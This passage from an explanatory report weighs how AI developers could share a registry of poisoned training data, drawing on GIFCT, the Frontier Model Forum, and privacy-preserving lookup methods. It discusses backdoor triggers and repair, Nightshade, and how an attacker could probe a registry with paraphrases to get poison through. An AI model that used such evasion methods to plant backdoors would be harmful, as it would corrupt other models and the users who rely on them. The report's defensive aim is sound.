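The repair made a newer model, Qwen3-8B, worse at ordinary requests. The repaired versions gave satisfactory answers to 77 to 81% of them, compared with 78 to 85% for the backdoored versions and 90% for a version trained only on clean data. The backdoors came from fine-tuning, so it isn't clear that the method would remove one that a model had learned from web pages. If a repair fails, the developer may have to delete the poisoned documents and retrain.

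### Keeping the old training data

A developer can search its old training data only if it has kept that data. Forethought proposes that AI companies record everything that goes into training a model, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, and use the records when they test the finished model. It is mainly concerned about an insider slipping in extra data, but the same records would let a company look up the teapot posts years later. Forethought calls the proposal a rough research note, and its author suspected that leading AI companies weren't doing this yet.

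Privacy and copyright are bigger obstacles to keeping training data than storage. A company may have promised to delete some of the data, or may not want to keep evidence of what it copied. At about four bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens of text take up 400 terabytes, and storing them costs little compared with training a model on them.

*Datasig*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a partial alternative: a tool that applies MinHash to a whole dataset, treating each item as a unit. The tool produces a fingerprint of 400 hashes, which a developer can keep after deleting the data. Anyone can then compare two fingerprints to estimate how much the datasets overlap, to within about 5 percentage points. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the tool estimated the overlap between the full training set and half of it at 52.5%, when the true figure was 50%.

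Such a fingerprint can show that two companies trained on much the same data, so a warning about one company's dataset probably applies to the other's, but it can't show whether the data included a few hundred particular documents. If a developer added the 300 teapot posts to a collection of a billion pages, the chance that any of the 400 hashes would change would be about one in 8,000.

A developer that can't keep the text could keep a list of page addresses and crawl dates, and look up the prankster's four blogs in it. At 100 bytes per page, a list of ten billion pages would fill one terabyte.

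## How GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum share between rival companies

A company that traces poisoned training data to its source still has to decide whether to tell its competitors. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is an example of rivals running a list together. Its members, mostly online platforms, share hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. The Frontier Model Forum is closer to this subject, because its members are large AI developers that have agreed they may tell one another about data poisoning, but it publishes much less than GIFCT about what its members share.

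### GIFCT's database of terrorist content

GIFCT began in 2017 with four members and had 39 by the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Seven joined that year, including TikTok, GitHub and the AI developer Anthropic. X, a founding member, left to focus on its own safety work. Applicants need a public rule against terrorism on their service, a way for users to report content and appeal decisions, regular transparency reports, and a public commitment to human rights. GIFCT's staff help companies that don't yet meet these conditions.

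A member must also sign an information-sharing agreement before it can use the hash database. The report names 23 companies and services that use the database or are connecting to it, and Anthropic is not among them. GIFCT says governments have no access.

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items. That is about six hashes per item, probably because members use several kinds of hash and upload slightly different copies of the same file. The table compares these items with those Thorley (2023) counted almost three years earlier in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*.

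| Type of item | March 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 280,000 | 329,000 |
| Videos | 90,000 | 79,000 |
| Documents | 200 | 200 |

The documents are PDFs, mainly attackers' manifestos and propaganda magazines. GIFCT extracts the text and computes a fingerprint called TLSH. The usual version of TLSH counts short combinations of characters and records which are common in the document and which are rare. Correcting a few typos barely changes these counts, so the fingerprint stays similar. This works well for manifestos because admirers want to read the attacker's own words, but someone poisoning training data can rewrite every sentence. Although manifestos are easier to match than poisoned data, GIFCT's collection of texts has hardly grown.

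GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) also allows hashes of web addresses from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that finds terrorist content and reports it to the companies hosting it. Hashing the addresses keeps any personal information in them out of the database. But if these are ordinary cryptographic hashes, each one matches only one exact address. A registry would need 300 hashes for the teapot posts and would still miss the prankster's next post. Hashes of the four blogs' domain names would cover the existing posts and the next one.

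### What qualifies as terrorist content

The 2022 rules allow three kinds of material. Members can add content from organisations on the UN sanctions list. They can add content that an attacker or accomplice made, if GIFCT has declared an incident. Other content must pass four tests:

1. The group behind it is not part of a government.
2. It carries a recognisable mark of a violent movement, such as a logo or slogan.
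3. The group's core ideology is hatred of people for a characteristic such as race or religion.
4. The content calls for violence.

A moderator can apply most of these tests by looking at the content, whereas confirming poisoned text usually takes a training run.

GIFCT's members also label each hash by the kind of content it refers to. About three-quarters of the hashes with behaviour labels are marked as glorifying terrorist acts, and only 2% as imminent threats. Recognising glorification takes judgement, so members that disagree about borderline cases can use the labels to choose which hashes to check. Similar labels in a registry of poisoned data could separate backdoors from advertising, faulty code and protest.

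### After a match

When someone uploads a video, the platform computes its hash and checks it against the database. GIFCT says a match sends the video to a human reviewer, who applies that platform's own rules, so one company might remove a clip that another allows in a news report. But GIFCT doesn't dictate how members use the hashes, so a member could presumably remove matches without a review.

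Reviewers can record whether they agree with an entry. By the end of 2025, only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback. The vast majority of it was positive, but that is little evidence about the other 98%, which a second company may never have reviewed. Checking another member's entry takes time and mostly benefits other members. Confirming that text is poisoned takes much longer than watching a video, so a poison registry that relied on voluntary feedback would probably get even less.

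Members sometimes withdraw hashes because their privacy rules required them to delete the original content, and without it they can't check whether the hash was right. A poison registry could avoid this by keeping a copy of each listed document.

### Secrecy, mistakes and removal on many platforms

Civil society groups objected to the database early on. In February 2020, several wrote to Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter about their "deep skepticism". In the letter, which is on the website of APC, a network of digital rights groups, they criticised GIFCT's vague definitions, warned about companies coordinating what they remove, and objected that governments increasingly treated GIFCT as a quasi-official body. They refused to apply for seats on GIFCT's advisory committee because they feared their presence would be "window-dressing".

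That July, WITNESS (2020), which helps people use video to defend human rights, published another letter with 14 other organisations. One complaint was that the database was expanding without transparency or a remedy for wrongful removals. If a platform mistakes footage of a war crime for propaganda and removes it, the person who filmed it can still post it elsewhere. But the footage may disappear from several sites if the platform also adds its hash to a shared database.

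Government pressure can make such a list hard for companies to ignore. Just Security described a European Commission proposal that called on platforms to use tools like the hash database more. A platform might then find it easier to remove every match than to explain why it left one online.

GIFCT's main answer is that each member decides for itself. It has also changed how it runs the database. GIFCT (2022) reported that its staff had taken over from the consortium of members and that it had published a human rights policy. Thorley adds that GIFCT reviewed a sample of hashes for the first time that year and published a code of conduct, though he says transparency and oversight need more work. GIFCT later asked START, a terrorism research group, for recommendations and promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to implement them during 2025.

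These changes don't fully address the criticism about remedies. The 2025 report lists four reasons members remove hashes, and none is a complaint from the person who posted the content. Users can appeal to each platform, but winning an appeal at one doesn't necessarily correct the database.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the six taking part that May: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about flaws in AI models (explicitly including data poisoning), threats such as hackers trying to steal the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

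The agreement also lets recipients use the information only for safety and security, which includes improving defences against data poisoning. A member that received the teapot warning could clean its data and test its models, but it wouldn't be allowed to use the warning to work out which websites a rival considers worth crawling.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and safety protocols. It mentions data poisoning only as something members may share information about, and it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether or how often members have warned each other about poisoned data.

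The Forum said in the same update that it would try sharing with other leading AI companies. No outside company appears to have joined by December 2026. The agreement leaves out Chinese developers, universities and small companies, many of which train on the same public web pages. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new safety standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, but even with shared standards, companies would still need a way to find out which pages to delete.

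A small group has advantages. The Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the people who work on a problem and spares them warnings they can't use. Six companies can also agree on a fingerprint format more easily than 60. If the six wanted to start a registry of poisoned data, their existing agreement would probably cover much of it.

### The planned government center

The US government's plan for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) has made little visible progress, and the center does not appear to have opened by December 2026. President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned the project to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's cyber office. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such center for a technology rather than an industry, and would probably help AI companies exchange warnings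 and brief the government.

Some attention has moved to a White House AI task force. In October, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the cybersecurity agency CISA had no visible part in it. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says the task force met on 12 November and discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It has not yet adopted any rules on this.

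### Legal protection for sharing

Companies in the US share information about cyberattacks under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows them to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the government. The act also limits their liability for doing so. APPA, an association of public power utilities, notes that it gives them some protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

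The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recounts in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that the law lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025, and again for several days after 30 January 2026. It now expires on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that industry groups want Congress to extend it to 2035. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that companies can't make long-term plans around a law renewed for months at a time.

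Even when the law is in force, it may not cover poisoned web pages. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) says the law's protections apply when companies work on AI cybersecurity through the agency's partnership with industry. A trigger that switches off a chatbot's safeguards looks much like an ordinary cyber threat. The teapot posts are a less clear case, because the prankster published recipes on public blogs and didn't break into any system.

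Antitrust law matters because a registry could look like an agreement among competitors to exclude someone. If six developers all deleted the articles of a kettle company that had tried to influence their chatbots, the company might sue them for an illegal boycott. It might also sue for defamation if the registry called it an attacker. A registry would probably face less legal risk if it let each member decide what to do after a match, as GIFCT does, and described what a document does to a model without making claims about its author's motives.

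The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will also share less if telling one another about a problem obliges them to report it to the authorities. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the 2015 law restricts how regulators can use shared information, but developers would first need to know that the law covers what they share.

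### When poisoning is a protest

Some people who poison training data say they are defending themselves or the public. Nightshade, a free tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, lets artists alter pictures before putting them online. It can slightly change the pixels in a painting of a dog so that people still see a dog, but an image generator trained on the painting picks up features of a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the generator may draw cats when asked for dogs. The researchers presented Nightshade as a way to make training on pictures without permission more expensive, so that developers have a reason to pay for licences.

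An artist might not mind appearing in a poison registry, because developers who delete the listed pictures stop training on that artist's work, which is what many artists want. The objection is that the registry would also make Nightshade less of a deterrent, since developers could easily skip the altered pictures and keep taking pictures from artists who don't use the tool. A registry run only by AI companies would then favor those companies in a dispute about copyright.

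Poison Fountain's organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it, so they would readily call their own material poison. The problem here is that the website owners who link to it may also publish good articles. If a registry listed their whole websites instead of just the addresses that deliver the faulty code, developers would lose those articles too.

In both cases, developers can agree that the data is bad for training without agreeing on whether its authors did anything wrong. A registry could therefore list these items under a neutral label such as "harmful to training". Its operators shouldn't pass the authors' names to the police or use the entry to justify ignoring an artist's request to be left out.

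### Who decides, and how a website could appeal

GIFCT's members can add a hash themselves if it meets the criteria. A poison registry could let members add entries too, but mark them as provisional until a second member had repeated the test. Someone other than the members should decide disputed cases, because the members are not neutral about artists, critics of AI companies or newspapers that are suing them. A small panel that included publishers, artists and outside researchers would be more credible than the members alone.

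A website owner would have to know about an entry before appealing it. Suppose a local newspaper quotes one of the teapot posts in an article about odd things on the internet, and a careless analyst lists the article. The newspaper couldn't tell that its article was listed, so the registry would have to notify it or let it look up its own pages.

The prankster also owns websites and could use the same lookup to check whether the four blogs were on the list, so proof of ownership doesn't show that an owner is honest. The registry could delay its answers, perhaps for 90 days, until members had repaired their models. The delay would do the newspaper fairly little harm, since removing a page affects a model only when a developer trains on the cleaned data.

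If the newspaper won its appeal, the registry would mark the entry as withdrawn and send the correction to every member. Members that had trained without the article would include it in their next training run, provided they still had a copy. That is a reasonable remedy for one article. But a newspaper whose whole archive had been excluded might have to wait months for a new model, so entries that cover entire websites should require stronger evidence from the start.

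### What a contributor gives away

A report about the teapot posts could reveal which pages a company had collected and what its filters had missed. It might also show that a product already on sale has a backdoor, which customers or regulators could ask about. If the company found the posts with an unusual method, a detailed report could reveal that method too.

The registry could remove the contributor's name before passing on an entry. With only six members, though, the others might guess it from the date or from which company had recently taken a model offline. Anonymity also makes it harder to spot when one company has copied another's verdict. As a compromise, the registry's staff could know the names but tell members only that two companies tested the posts independently.

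Members also have a reason to use others' findings without contributing their own. Suppose that finding and confirming a campaign costs $60,000, and that each of six developers gains $20,000 from removing it. Together they gain $120,000, so the work is worth doing. But a company that does it alone loses $40,000 while the other five gain $20,000 each without paying, so all six may wait for someone else to do it.

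VirusTotal dealt with this by requiring companies that wanted others' verdicts to contribute their own scanners. Requiring a minimum number of entries would work less well for poison, because members could meet the minimum with ordinary spam. Having all six pay $10,000 for a shared team would work better, and would leave each $10,000 ahead. The team could also test members' entries, so that confirming them didn't depend on anyone's spare time.

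Admitting to a backdoor is embarrassing even with a shared team, so members need rules like the Forum's on how others may use the information, and some confidence that their rivals will admit to problems too.

### Checking a list without exposing it

Developers may not want to show a registry their training data, and a registry may not want to give every developer its whole list. The simplest way to reveal less is hash-prefix lookup, which websites that check for leaked passwords already use. For example, the hash of the sentence about the fox and the dog in the first section begins with `2fd4e`. To check that sentence, a developer sends only those five characters, the registry returns every listed hash that starts with them, and the developer looks for a full match on its own computer.

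Five characters allow about a million prefixes, so a registry with a million entries would return about one hash per request. A university group checking 10,000 documents would see about 1% of the list. The group's requests would reveal little about its data to the registry, because about 9,500 of every ten billion web pages share any given prefix.

This doesn't work for a large developer. Its ten billion pages would cover every prefix, so it would receive the whole list. The registry could ask for ten characters instead, which allow about 1.1 trillion prefixes. But then the registry could compute the prefix of a particular newspaper article and check whether the developer had sent it. The chance that any of the developer's other pages had the same prefix would be less than 1%, so a match would be strong evidence that the developer had the article.

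Private set intersection avoids this choice by letting two parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. One version relies on the fact that raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to 5 and then 3. In a toy example with these powers, both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, and the hash of a teapot post is 4.

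1. The developer picks a secret power, 3. It computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and sends 18 to the registry.
2. The registry picks its own secret power, 5. It raises 18 to that power, gets a remainder of 3, and sends 3 back.
3. The registry also raises its own entry to the power of 5. Since 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 12, it sends 12 to the developer.
4. The developer raises 12 to the power of 3 and gets a remainder of 3. The two results agree, so the post is on the list.

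An ordinary page with a hash of 9 would become 6 and match nothing. Real systems use numbers so large that neither side can work backwards to the other's hashes. The developer learns which of its pages match, and the registry learns only how many pages the developer checked.

The amount of computing is manageable. At 100 microseconds per operation, two operations for each of ten billion pages would take about 560 processor-hours, or just over half an hour on 1,000 processors. The method finds only exact copies when run on whole documents, but the parties could run it on MinHash bands instead. With 20 bands per page, that would take about 20 times as much computing and find many lightly edited copies too. Searching for a trigger or for similar meanings this way would be much harder.

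An independent intermediary could hold the list and run those searches on each developer's data, perhaps using a sealed computer in the developer's own data centre that reports only the matching pages. This is more flexible than the other methods, but everyone has to trust the intermediary's staff and security. If it kept records of what each developer had, a court could also order it to hand them over.

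| Method | What the registry learns about the data | What the developer learns about the list | Searches it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-prefix lookup | The start of each page's hash | All entries with the same prefixes | Exact copies in small collections |
| Private set intersection | The number of pages | Matching entries and the size of the list | Exact or lightly edited copies in large collections |
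| Trusted intermediary | Whatever its staff or software can see | Matching pages | Nearly any search, including triggers |

None of these methods stops a dishonest user from checking whether their own poison is in the registry. The prankster could join as a small developer, submit the 300 posts as training data and see which ones matched.

### Access for small developers

Small developers have the most to gain from a registry, because they can't afford large teams to look for poison. But an open lookup that recognises reworded documents would help attackers considerably. The best recall that Krishna and colleagues measured on paraphrases was 97.3%. If the lookup matched that, an attacker who published 250 paraphrases of listed documents without checking them would get about seven past it. With access to the lookup, the attacker could write about 9,300, check them all and publish only the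 250 or so that passed.

Limiting each user to 100 checks a day would stretch that to three months, but an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in a day, so the registry would need to know who its users were. GIFCT's practice of helping smaller applicants meet its conditions would be worth copying, though a requirement for regular transparency reports might put off a three-person university research group.

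Exact hashes are safer to publish. Attackers already know that changing one character in a document defeats an exact hash, so the list mainly reveals which documents somebody has found. If those documents contain a dangerous trigger, the registry should still wait to publish their hashes until members have repaired their models. BSR, a consultancy that advised the Tech Coalition on a similar programme, suggests sharing some information publicly and some only with selected groups. A poison registry could publish old exact hashes and share new entries, triggers and looser fingerprints only with members whose identity it has checked.

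Many small developers wouldn't need to use the registry themselves because they often start from a public dataset. If the dataset's publisher had access to the registry and removed the listed documents before each release, these developers would benefit by downloading the new version. Attackers could compare the old and new versions to see what was removed, as they could with LAION-5B, but they couldn't test new documents against the registry before publishing them.
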